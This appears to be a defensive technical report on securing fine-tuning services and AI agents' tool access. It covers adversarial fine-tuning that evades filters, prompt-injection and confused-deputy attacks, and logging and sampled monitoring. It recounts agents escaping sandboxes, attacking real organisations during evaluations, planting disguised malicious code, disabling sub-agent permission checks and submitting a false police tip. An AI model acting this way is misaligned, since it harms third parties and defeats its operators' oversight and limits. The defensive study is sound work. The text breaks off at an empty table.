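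Providers can defend a fine-tuning service by screening the training data. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) cites OpenAI's practice of rejecting files with too many examples that breach its usage policies. Such a filter checks each example separately, and the paper demonstrates attacks in which no single example would be flagged. It finds the same weakness in systems that check a tuned model's conversations one at a time. According to the paper, a defender who relies only on such checks "demonstrably cannot win".

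Some researchers try to make the training itself resistant to misuse. In *Antibody* (2026), the provider prepares the model before offering it, then limits the influence of harmful examples during the customer's job. This suits a managed service, where the provider controls both stages. But *Antibody* assumes that a customer's file mixes harmless and harmful examples, and the attacks that defeat screening don't use such files.

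The remaining option is to test the tuned model before anyone may use it. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 for this in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. The agent could read the training data, question the model before and after tuning, and run a set of 330 harmful requests, adapting them to what it found in the data. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested the agent on eight models tuned with known attacks and five tuned for ordinary purposes, auditing each model 20 times with each set of tools the agent was given.

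| What the agent could use | Attacks caught with no false alarms | Attacks caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Fixed set of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data, questions and adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus data summaries and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The table supports giving the auditor the training data, which a managed service has and an outside tester usually lacks. The headline result of 56.2 per cent is less reliable, because each set of tools produced only 100 audits of harmless models. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is therefore a single audit, and that audit makes the difference between catching 6 per cent of attacks and catching 56 per cent. The 45.3 per cent caught with no false alarms looks like a sounder basis for a real system.

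Even the better figure would leave a provider with many false alarms to check. If one in 1,000 of its 100,000 jobs were malicious, the auditor would flag 56 of the 100 malicious jobs and 999 of the harmless ones, so about 95 per cent of its alarms would be false. Some of these would still be useful, because Egler and colleagues found that the agent sometimes scored harmless jobs highly after noticing real weaknesses that the training had accidentally introduced.

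*Localize-and-Detect* (October 2026) reaches similar detection rates on a narrower problem, finding models that someone has poisoned to misbehave on one kind of task. It first narrows the possible tasks to three, then tests those. It identified the right task in 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models, and raised no false alarms on the matching clean models. Most of the misses came from the first step, which included the right task among the three for only 73 of the Llama models and 81 of the Qwen models.

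*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect harmful fine-tuning without running the model, using only the change in its weights. The method first trains reference models on answers that comply with harmful requests, on refusals, and on ordinary tasks such as mathematics. From these it calculates an average harmful change and an average harmless one. For an unknown model, it finds the amounts of the two, *γ*(harmful) and *γ*(harmless), that together come closest to the model's actual change. The score is *γ*(harmful) / (*γ*(harmful) + *γ*(harmless)), so a model that has mostly learnt to comply with harmful requests scores near the top of the range.

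Bao and colleagues trained 760 models from four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, varying the harmful share of the data from 0% to 100%. The score almost always rose with the harmful share, with rank correlations of at least 0.986. They also trained pairs of models on the same harmful questions, one with compliant answers and one with refusals. The scores separated the two, so the method was detecting what the model had learnt to do, not merely the presence of dangerous subjects.

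They compared detectors by the chance that each gives a harmful model a higher score than a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their method scored between 0.911 and 1.000 in four settings, including one with entirely new data. *CANARY* (2026), which examines a model's activations, scored between 0.66 and 0.73 in the same tests. Looking inside a model is attractive because tests of its answers can miss harmful training data. In CANARY's own experiments, such tests detected nothing until at least 7.5 per cent of the training data was harmful, and at that point only 4 of 30 answers revealed the problem.

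Providers have reasons not to rely on the new method yet. Another competing method scored below 0.5 in all four settings, which suggests it was poorly suited to the comparison. All four settings used openly harmful answers, which a data filter has a fair chance of catching. The attacks that Egler and colleagues studied got past such filters, and a provider would want the weight-based score tested against them. Still, the method fits a managed service unusually well, because the provider already has the base model and every adapter, and four to eight reference models of each type worked nearly as well as the full set of 16.

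Monitoring the tuned model while people use it has the least evidence behind it. Egler and colleagues left it to future work, and it is subject to the known limit on checking single conversations. Monitors that follow one account over many conversations may do better. Redwood considers covert misuse of the training interface an open problem even when the users are a laboratory's own staff.

With detection rates of around half, keeping the adapter matters more than any one test. A provider that holds every adapter can recheck them all when a better detector appears and delete those that fail. It can't do that with adapters that customers have downloaded, so refusing all exports is a sensible rule for a powerful base model.

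### Who may use a model trained on private documents

A model can repeat or paraphrase parts of its training data, so giving someone a tuned model can amount to giving her the documents. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft staff, proposes that companies that fine-tune on internal files let a person use the model only if she has permission to read every sensitive document in its training data.

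Their example has three employees, Alice, Bob and Charlie. If the company trains a model on documents that only Alice and Charlie may read, then only they may use the model. If the company wants all three to use the model, it must leave out every document that any of them is not allowed to read.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose all three may read 400 product notes, Alice and Charlie may also read 300 salary records, and only Alice may read 50 merger plans.

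| Who may use the model | Documents it can train on | Documents × users |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob and Charlie | 400 | 1,200 |
| Alice and Charlie | 700 | 1,400 |
| Alice | 750 | 750 |

When the administrator has no preference, Bhatt and colleagues suggest choosing the group with the largest product of documents and users, here Alice and Charlie. Finding the best group exactly is very slow for a large company, so they take each existing list of permitted readers as a candidate, find the documents that everyone on it may read, and add anyone else who may read all of those documents. Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies fine-tune models on their own data. Choosing Alice and Charlie leaves Bob without an adapter, so the company might train a second one on the product notes for everybody. Adapters are small enough to make this practical.

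The rule is severe, and Bhatt and colleagues defend it by citing the weaknesses of less restrictive methods. Software can remove names and account numbers from the training data, but the rest of a confidential strategy would remain. An output filter can't tell whether an answer came from a document that this particular user may not read. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the model during training, which protects single records, but using it to protect a pay policy that runs through hundreds of records greatly reduces the model's quality.

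Tinker's permissions don't enforce this rule. The Sampler role lets someone use a model without seeing the training runs behind it, which is convenient but leaks information if the training data is sensitive. A user can also start a training run in one project from a checkpoint in another. Thinking Machines checks that she has the necessary permissions in both, but the new model belongs to the new run's project, whose other members may have no right to the data used to train the checkpoint. The Manager has to check who has a right to the data in both cases.

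Permissions also change after training. If Charlie leaves the pay team, he loses access to the salary records, and he should lose access to the model on the same day. The service therefore has to keep a list of the documents used to train each adapter and check it against current permissions whenever someone asks to use the model. If the company restricts one salary record to Alice alone, it must either end Charlie's access to the model or retrain it without that record.

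Bhatt and colleagues apply the same principle to anyone who receives the model's output. When Alice uses an AI assistant to draft a reply to Bob, the assistant should use only material that both of them may read. By that rule, she couldn't use the model trained on salary records to write to him at all, even though she may read all the records herself.

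## Giving AI agents limited access to tools

If Alice's assistant can send replies as well as draft them, an outsider without her password can try to get her salary records by writing her a message that causes the assistant to send them.

This risk comes from how an AI agent decides what to do. An ordinary program follows its code, so an auditor can read the code of a nightly training job and see which files it will open. An agent is a model that works towards a goal by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. It bases these choices on text, much of which comes from strangers. Someone can put a sentence that looks like an instruction into a web page or an email, and the model may follow it because it receives the user's request and the stranger's sentence in one stream. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

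Training makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, in a benchmark by the testing company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 per cent after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's behaviour. An attacker who sent one message to each of 10,000 equally resistant assistants could expect about ten successes.

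An agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's models have broken out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, to finish a task, and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody wrote down. Anthropic therefore first limits what an agent can reach, and treats training and supervision as further layers.

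### One request, from the researcher to the storage company

Suppose the drug-interaction researcher asks an assistant on her laptop to fetch the March report from her project's file store. The store offers its files through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools. It acts as a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents, and it keeps the files themselves with an outside storage company. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows a similar request through the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026:

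1. The assistant asks the file store for the report without any token. The store refuses, and its refusal points to a document naming the token service it trusts. It should also name the scope the assistant needs, such as permission to read files.
2. The assistant opens the token service's page in the researcher's browser. She signs in there, sees what the assistant is asking for and approves it. The assistant never handles her password.
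3. The token service returns a one-time code, and the assistant exchanges it for a token. When it opened the page, the assistant sent a fingerprint of a random secret. It now reveals the secret, so a thief who intercepted the code alone could not use it.
4. The assistant repeats its request with the token. The file store checks that the token service issued the token for this store, that it has not expired, and that its scope covers reading.
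5. The file store fetches the report from the storage company, using a separate token of its own.

| Hop | Credential | Whose identity it carries | Where permission should narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to assistant | Her login on the laptop | Hers | She asks for one report, but no software enforces that yet |
| Assistant to token service | Her sign-in and the assistant's identifier | Hers and the assistant's | From everything she may do to reading one project's files |
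| Assistant to file store | The access token | Hers, with the assistant as holder | The store checks each call against the token and its own rules |
| File store to storage company | A separate token | The file store's | One folder, ideally for this request only |

The last hop, from the file store to the storage company, is the easiest to get wrong. The storage company can identify the file store but not the researcher. If the file store's token gives access to every project's folder, the file store itself has to make sure that the researcher gets only her own project's files. A token exchange could identify both the researcher and the file store to the storage company, but MCP requires only that the token the file store sends to the storage company differ from the one it received.

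The store must not forward the researcher's token to the storage company. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that the storage company's logs might then attribute the request to the wrong party, and that an attacker who broke into one service could use the token at any other service that accepted it.

### What the protocol leaves open

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional and defines it only for tool servers that agents reach over the web. A server can also run on the user's own computer and take its credentials from settings already there. It then has the same privileges as the application that started it. A researcher who installs such a server from an unknown author without a sandbox gives that author's code the same access to her laptop as the assistant has, and no token limits that access.

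When the Model Context Protocol runs over the web, it uses bearer tokens, so a thief can use a stolen token until it expires. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore recommends short-lived tokens. Every server must also reject tokens meant for another server, but some token services don't record a token's intended server (its "audience").

The rules on scope are weaker. If the first refusal names no scope, the assistant should request every scope that the server publishes. The protocol intends that list to be minimal, but *Security Best Practices* counts publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake. If a server author makes that mistake, an assistant that follows the rule will request everything. The argument for the rule is that a general-purpose assistant can't know what an unfamiliar server's scopes mean, so the token service and the user should choose.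 That leaves the user to evaluate a long list, and the same document warns that people turn down requests that list too many scopes.

Permissions also tend to grow during a job. When an agent attempts something its token doesn't cover, the server refuses and names the missing scope. The agent should then request a new token that combines that scope with all its earlier ones, so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. If the researcher's assistant reads files at nine o'clock and deletes one at ten, it may hold permission to delete for the rest of the day. A second token that lasts a few minutes would be safer for rare and dangerous operations, and the protocol allows agents to handle refusals in other ways.

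Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six authorisation changes in the July revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and finds that none introduces a new concept. They apply established web practice to agents, which deal with more token services than most applications do. This exposes agents to hostile token services, which can trick them into handing over an authorisation code issued by an honest service. Agents must now check that the issuer named in each response matches the one they recorded at the start of the authorisation request. The check only helps if honest services name themselves, which the protocol so far recommends but does not require.

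Dissanayaka points to a problem that none of these changes solves. The researcher consents once, and the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later in ways she never pictured. A valid token proves that she granted a permission, but not that she wanted this use of it.

### Whose name is on the credential

A laboratory can let an agent use its user's credential, give the agent its own identity, or issue a delegated token that names both the user and the agent.

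| Design | What the tool server sees | The most the agent can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed credential | The researcher | Everything she can do | Logs can't separate her actions from the agent's, and cancelling the credential locks her out too |
| Agent's own identity | The agent | Everything that anyone has granted to the agent | People who can instruct the agent gain permissions they lack themselves |
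| Delegated token | The agent acting for the researcher | Only what she, the agent and the task all allow | Every service has to understand and enforce both names |

Letting an agent borrow the researcher's credentials is the easiest arrangement, and it is the default when an agent runs in the researcher's own terminal. Giving the agent its own identity suits overnight work that isn't done for a particular person. It works badly when many people share the agent, because if the agent may read salary records and Bob may not, Bob can get them by asking the agent. A delegated token avoids this problem as long as services check the permissions of both the user and the agent. If the researcher may read 40 projects, the laboratory allows the agent to read five of those, and today's task concerns one, the token should cover only that one.

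Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, keeps the user's credentials in the password store on her computer. The agent can run code only in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, which receives a token with narrower permissions for that session. Revoking this token leaves the user's own credentials unchanged. Anthropic has not settled whether agents in general should have their own identity or inherit their user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may be a blend of the two.

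The standards are at a similar stage. MCP recommends a draft called Client ID Metadata Documents, in which an application identifies itself by the web address of a description it publishes. Two parties that have never dealt with each other can then start work without registration. But as Dissanayaka stresses, the address identifies the application and does not authenticate a particular running agent. On a user's own computer, even the application's identity is uncertain, because another program can give the same address and listen for the reply on the same machine.

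A second draft lets a company decide centrally which tools its employees' agents may use. Normally each employee approves each tool server. Under MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, the employee signs in once, and the company's identity provider applies the security team's policy. The provider then issues a signed statement called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG). Atlassian, a software company that supports it, describes the ID-JAG as made for one specific token service. That service still issues the access token, so the tool's owner keeps control. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) reports that the extension became stable on 18 June 2026 and names Anthropic, Microsoft and the identity company Okta among its adopters. InfoQ (2026) reported that companies whose identity provider doesn't support the extension need a fallback.

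Central control spares employees a stream of approval pages they would soon stop reading. But it also removes a chance for one of them to notice an odd request, so a mistake in the company's policy affects everyone at once.

### An agent that may read mail and send mail

The term "confused deputy" comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. The article describes a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics into a directory that also held a company's billing records. A user told the compiler to write debugging output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to detect that it was using its permission for someone who lacked it.

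A mail agent can make the same mistake. Suppose the researcher's assistant is allowed to read her mail and send mail in her name. An outsider emails her to ask for her unpublished results and gives an address to send them to. She tells the assistant to deal with the morning's messages.

1. The assistant reads the outsider's message, as she has allowed it to.
2. It follows the request and searches her mailbox for the results. The same permission covers this.
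3. It sends them to the address in the message, using its permission to send.

The mail server accepts each call because the token is genuine and has the right audience and sufficient scope. Nobody has stolen a credential, so changing a password would not help. The problem is that the two permissions together let anyone who can write to the researcher ask the agent for the contents of her mailbox. A security team should test the permissions of any role in combination to find problems like this.

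*OpenClaw agent leaked mock AWS keys and CRM data in phishing tests*, from the security company Varonis, shows that a phishing request need not be clever to fool an AI agent. Varonis gave an agent a mailbox and ran four phishing simulations, with mixed results. In one, the agent sent mock cloud keys and database passwords to an outside Gmail address after a casual email from "Dan" asked for credentials. Four simulations by a security vendor can't show how often agents fall for such requests.

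Each way of narrowing the agent's scope makes it less useful. The agent could write drafts for the researcher to send, which works as long as she reads them first. It could send mail only within the laboratory, but then it could not answer her outside collaborators. The laboratory could withdraw permission to send once the agent has read a message from outside, but reading outside mail is most of the agent's job. A less drastic version uses two agents. The first has no tools. It reads the message and returns a few fixed fields, such as the sender and a proposed meeting time. The second acts on those fields. Anthropic warns that this can backfire if the second agent trusts the first agent's output more than it would trust the raw message.

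Removing an agent's permission to send mail doesn't stop it from sending information out if it can still open web pages. The agent can put text in a web address, and requesting the page delivers that text to the site's owner. Whoever writes the scope has to treat every tool that passes text to outsiders as a way of sending.

MCP servers can themselves become confused deputies. Some act as go-betweens, connecting many AI applications to one outside service under a single shared registration. When the researcher approves the go-between, the outside service leaves a cookie in her browser so that it won't show the approval page again. An attacker can then register his own application with the go-between and send her a link. If she clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the approval page, and the go-between sends the attacker's application a code that it can exchange for access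 in her name. The Model Context Protocol requires such servers to prevent this by getting the user's approval for each application before they contact the outside service.

### Checking each call outside the model

A scope such as "send mail" is too coarse to prevent leaks, because the harm depends on the recipient and the contents. A policy check between the agent and the tool can examine both. A rule might let the agent send an attachment only to people who already have access to the file. Because the rule is fixed, the text of an email cannot override it. The tool server should also run its own checks, and *Security Best Practices* describes relying on token scopes alone as a mistake.

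Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at first relied on users to limit its actions. It could read files freely but asked before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93 per cent of the requests. Most requests were presumably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic also found that users paid less attention the more requests they saw. Anthropic then added a sandbox that allowed changes inside the project folder and blocked the network by default, which cut requests by 84 per cent.

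Anthropic's next step, called auto mode, lets a classifier decide whether to allow an action. The classifier blocks about four in every 1,000 harmless commands. It misses about 17 per cent of overeager actions, meaning those that go beyond what the user wanted. If an agent tried four such actions and the classifier judged each independently, at least one would get through about half the time. Anthropic describes auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

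Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, noted that auto mode nevertheless became the default in most Claude Code plans on 14 August 2026. Later that month he discussed tests in which the classifier let an agent start a malicious process. In a few runs the agent noticed the process and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the command. Willison agreed with the tester that unattended agents should run in a sandbox with restricted network access and no accessible credentials.

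Fixed rules also fail when they check the wrong thing. Claude Cowork could connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own, which it needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain instructions and an attacker's key to Anthropic's service. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The rule checked the destination address but not whose account would receive the data. Anthropic now lets through only requests that use the session's own token. It concluded that approving an address grants access to every function available there.

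A check also has to start early enough. Before January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a downloaded project included a settings file containing a command, and Claude Code ran it at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code read such files only after the user agrees.

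A related problem is that an injected instruction can survive in the notes an agent keeps between sessions. Even if the laboratory issues a new credential the next morning, the agent that receives it will read the injected instruction again.

### Tracking where data came from

A rule that checks only the recipient's address can't distinguish an address the researcher supplied from one a stranger supplied. Some designs therefore label each piece of data with its source and keep that label attached throughout the task. For example, if the researcher asks the assistant to send Bob the time of the next project meeting, which is somewhere in her mail, the time would be labeled as coming from her mail.

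1. A planning model reads only her request and writes a short program: find the latest message about the meeting, extract the time, and send it to Bob.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and extracts the time.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels the time as coming from that message and Bob's address as coming from her contacts.
4. Before the assistant sends anything, a rule checks the labels. It might require that recipients come from the researcher or her contacts, and that each recipient may see the data in the message.

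An instruction in a stranger's message never reaches the planning model, so it can't add a step to the program. The message can still contain a false meeting time, which the assistant will pass on.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, works this way. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as handling mail and bank payments, where some of the data contains injected instructions. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. The additional failures are mainly on requests that can't be planned without reading untrusted text, such as "do what Bob asks in his email". Somebody also has to write the rules for each tool, and if a rule is too strict, the user has to decide whether to allow the action and may approve it without looking.

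### What agents did with their access in 2026

In February 2026, in an internal test, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt and persuaded him to run it in Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with an instruction to read the file holding his Amazon cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The test repeated a single prompt, so it doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed in general.

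The user himself gave the instruction, so training the model to resist strangers doesn't help. Anthropic accepts that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. A sandbox confined to the project folder would have kept the credentials out of reach, and a block on outgoing connections would have stopped them from leaving. A narrower token for the agent would have made no difference, because the agent took a different credential from the disk.

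In an accident at Anthropic, permissions widened as one agent handed work to others. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because the session wasn't monitored. The mistake would have been harmless if the cluster had let each agent delete only jobs it had started. A system that enforced attenuation would also have kept the sub-agents within the first agent's permissions. Anthropic has since added controls that would very probably have prevented the bypass.

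The incidents in which Claude models attacked real companies during cybersecurity evaluations show a limit of narrow credentials. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* recounts that Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic later found a seventh, from January. In four of the runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name matched the fictional target's and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's application and stopped after identifying the target as real.

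The seventh run involved an early version of Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally broke its practice target and tried eight times to leave the exercise, but had no working command for ending the task. It had an open internet connection that it should not have had, and it went on to find a stranger's machine, read a password in a file and log in as administrator.

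In several of these cases the agents got in with passwords and keys they found along the way. Blocking outgoing connections would have stopped that, but limiting the agents' own credentials would not have. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

The prompts had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access and had not defined which systems were in scope. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to list the permitted targets and to phrase limits as instructions. The evidence that this helps is mixed, so a written scope can't replace one that software enforces. When researchers replayed the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.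 In a simulated version of its incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Checking individual calls would have worked better. Anthropic ran its classifiers on the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that auto mode would have blocked two of them, and the cyber safeguards on Fable 5 would have blocked all three.

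Even narrowly scoped access can fail if an agent breaks the software that enforces it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during an evaluation its models had escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw and then attacked Hugging Face. The sandbox is therefore part of the trusted computing base for any claim that an agent can't reach the internet. Anthropic has since moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation, and it asks partners to have a model try to escape each sandbox before using it. It also wants API keys kept outside the test environment, where an agent can't read them.

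The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given its test agents internet access. According to ai.rud.is, the institute ran one exercise 122 times with several models, and agents acted against real targets in ten runs. They took 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, the agent offered a public software project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside, then used a second account of its own to make the change look approved. Restricting the agents to a list of permitted addresses would have kept them away from that project.

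AI agents with ordinary web access have misused it even when nobody had asked for an attack. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to work out where a photograph was taken. It could not click through a government property map, so it found access tokens and queried the map's server directly. For a statistics task, the same model requested a token from a state agency's website to get data without paying the fee. Claude Haiku 4.5, which testers had told to perform example tasks on random pages, filled in a police form with a false tip about an unsolved killing. In all three cases, permission to use the web in practice covered reading pages, submitting forms and presenting tokens. A tool that could only fetch public pages would have prevented these actions, but it would also have ruled out tasks that need a form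 or a login. Anthropic has since heavily restricted what models can do with its web-fetching tool.

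## Logging, testing and withdrawing access

Anthropic found out about the sub-agent that deleted other people's jobs only because the jobs had disappeared. According to ai.rud.is, the company was not logging the employee's use of AI, and its automated monitoring did not cover it. If the agent had copied files instead, Anthropic might not have noticed. A laboratory that issues scoped credentials also needs to record what people and programs do with them, and be able to withdraw them in time.

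### What a record must hold

Suppose the laboratory learns on Friday that someone copied the drug-interaction researcher's token on Tuesday. To work out what the thief did, an investigator needs a log entry like the following for every request made with that token.

| Field | Example | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday 13:20:07 | The order of events |
| Person and program | The researcher, through the fine-tuning service | Whether a person or a program acted |
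| Credential | The token's number, and the number of the token it came from | What else the same token and its offshoots did |
| Machine | Fingerprint of the key that signed the request | Whether the request came from her laptop |
| Operation and resource | Read one base model, named by its file fingerprint | Exactly which weights the program opened |
| Decision | Allowed, under version 41 of the policy | Whether the rule was wrong or the software ignored it |
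| Approval | A named manager, at 12:40, for this job | Whether anyone agreed to this operation |
| Exemptions | None | Which safeguards were off |
| What left | 3 megabytes of answers, to her laptop | Whether a copy may exist elsewhere |

The investigator searches the log for the token's number, finds any narrower tokens that programs obtained with it, and adds up the data sent out using all of these tokens. If the total is 3 megabytes, nobody used that token to copy a terabyte of weights. This figure should come from the network equipment as well as the fine-tuning service, because an intruder who controls the service can write false entries. Preventing administrators from editing the log requires separate controls. The log should also include refused requests, since a burst of refusals from an unfamiliar machine may be the first sign of a theft. It should never include the token itself,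 because anyone who read the log could then use it.

At 500 bytes each, these entries would take up only about 180 gigabytes a year for a million requests a day. Transcripts of what people asked and what the model answered take up far more space, and customers often don't want the developer to keep them. Anthropic is moving towards keeping them for 30 days on its most capable models, even for customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing. It argues that a hacking campaign may consist of requests that each look harmless, and says it caught several hijacked customer accounts or keys only by looking across many requests. That is a good reason to keep transcripts, but some of the incidents below went unnoticed for much longer than 30 days.

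### Permissions that nobody uses

The log also helps to find permissions that nobody needs. The security team lists everything each person and program may do, including permissions that come with a role, and crosses off whatever appears in the log for the past 90 days. It can then withdraw most of the remaining permissions.

Suppose 200 people may merge adapters but only 12 did so in that time. If attackers take over 1% of accounts each year, they will get about two accounts a year that can merge. Withdrawing the other 188 permissions reduces this to about one every eight years. The same comparison of granted and used permissions also finds permissions that are too broad, such as a key that can call ten models but has only ever called one.

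The team will sometimes withdraw a permission that somebody needs. A researcher who merges an adapter once every 90 days on average, at irregular times, has a 37 per cent chance of not merging one in any given 90 days. She should be able to get the permission back within minutes of asking, or her colleagues will start using permissions needlessly just to keep them. The laboratory hopes never to use its emergency permissions, so it should exempt them from withdrawal for disuse and test them in drills.

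The list also has to include credentials held by suppliers, which are easy to forget because their holders don't appear in the staff database.

### Two weeks to detect, 90 minutes to revoke

The contractors reached Mythos Preview in 2026 with a key obtained through a supplier's platform. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) adds details from Anthropic's August risk report. The contractors used the key on models outside their assigned work, and the route stayed open for several weeks. It led to Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks, during which the model ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, cut it off within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

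The time to detect runs from the first misuse until the company finds out, and the time to revoke runs from then until the stolen credential stops working. Revocation took 90 minutes, less than half a per cent of the total when counting only the two weeks in which Mythos Preview was exposed. Noticing the problem after one day would have saved nearly two weeks.

The contractors' key allowed more than their work required. If each project had had its own key, limited to that project's models, the contractors' first call to Mythos Preview would have failed and left a refusal in the log. Even without such a limit, the security team could have received an alert when a key called a model for the first time. Replacing the key every hour would have helped only if the contractors couldn't use the same flaw to get each new key.

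Ninety minutes is quick for a security team, but a program making ten requests a second could collect 54,000 answers in that time, more than five times the roughly 10,000 transcripts that Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack requires. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a newsletter commentary that quotes the report at length, describes distillation as a far greater worry in this case than biological weapons. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. The harm from a delay depends on what the key allows, so a laboratory should set a separate target for how quickly it revokes each kind of permission. For permission to read weights, no target is fast enough without a cap on outbound data.

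### An exemption that switched off its own record

Anthropic had a setting for internal use that switched off some misuse filters, and it ended up being applied to the traffic from the outside firms whose workers rate and correct its models' answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, none of that traffic went through the filters for biological weapons. About 50,000 people had this access and exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic had left the vetting to the firms, many of which couldn't have screened out even the less capable of the weapon-makers that it plans for. It concedes that such a person could probably have been hired, for instance as a red-teamer, someone paid to provoke harmful answers.

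The setting stopped the filters from blocking messages and the system from recording which messages the filters would have flagged. Reviewers therefore received nothing from this traffic for eleven months, just as they would have if there had been nothing to report.

An exemption must never turn off logging, so blocking and logging should be separate settings, and an exemption should be able to change only the first. The classifier then still examines every message and logs what it would have blocked, which is also the best evidence of whether the exemption is safe. The log should also name the people the exemption covers and the person who approved it, and give an expiry date. If Anthropic's exemption had needed renewal every 30 days, someone would have had to explain about ten times why 50,000 outsiders needed it.

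Two simple checks could have caught the mistake early. The first is to count flags for each source of traffic and raise an alarm when a busy source produces none. Anthropic's later search flagged about 100 transcripts for each month of the gap, so a month with none would have stood out, though the comparison is rough because that search used a different classifier. The second is to send a test message through every route once a day and confirm that the filter blocks it. This test would have failed on the first day.

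Anthropic could review these conversations only because it had kept the transcripts. Claude Sonnet 5 examined every message that people sent during the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, which used the same system, and 378 of the rest came from red-teaming exercises. Employees read the other 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have served either a good or a bad purpose. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most conversations were short, while serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated exchanges.

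That is reassuring about obvious misuse but leaves gaps. Employees read only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged or that came from red-teaming, so they couldn't tell how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could have estimated this by hiding known harmful conversations among the rest and counting how many Sonnet 5 found. The search also covered only what people wrote, so it could miss dangerous answers to innocent-looking questions.

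A weapon-maker hired as a red-teamer would have left his transcripts in the group that employees checked least. If the 30 transcripts they read came from the flagged 378, a single transcript showing misuse had a 92 per cent chance of going unread. For the sample to have a 95 per cent chance of including misuse, about 35 of the 378 would have had to contain it.

Anthropic concluded that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It had not counted the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report, and has since raised its assessment of the risk in that period from very low to low. A laboratory can avoid this kind of omission by listing every route to its models and checking each one against the log.

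### What sampled monitoring can catch

An appendix to Anthropic's August report describes how the company monitors internal use of its models. Claude models read a share of the traffic after the fact and flag signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to avoid oversight. The share depends on where the traffic comes from.

If a monitor checks a random fraction *s* of events, each event goes unchecked with probability 1 − *s*. The probability that all *m* events go unchecked is (1 − *s*)^*m*, so the probability of checking at least one is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*. The table applies this formula to four of Anthropic's sampling rates.

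| Traffic | Share checked | 1 event | 10 events | 100 events | 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
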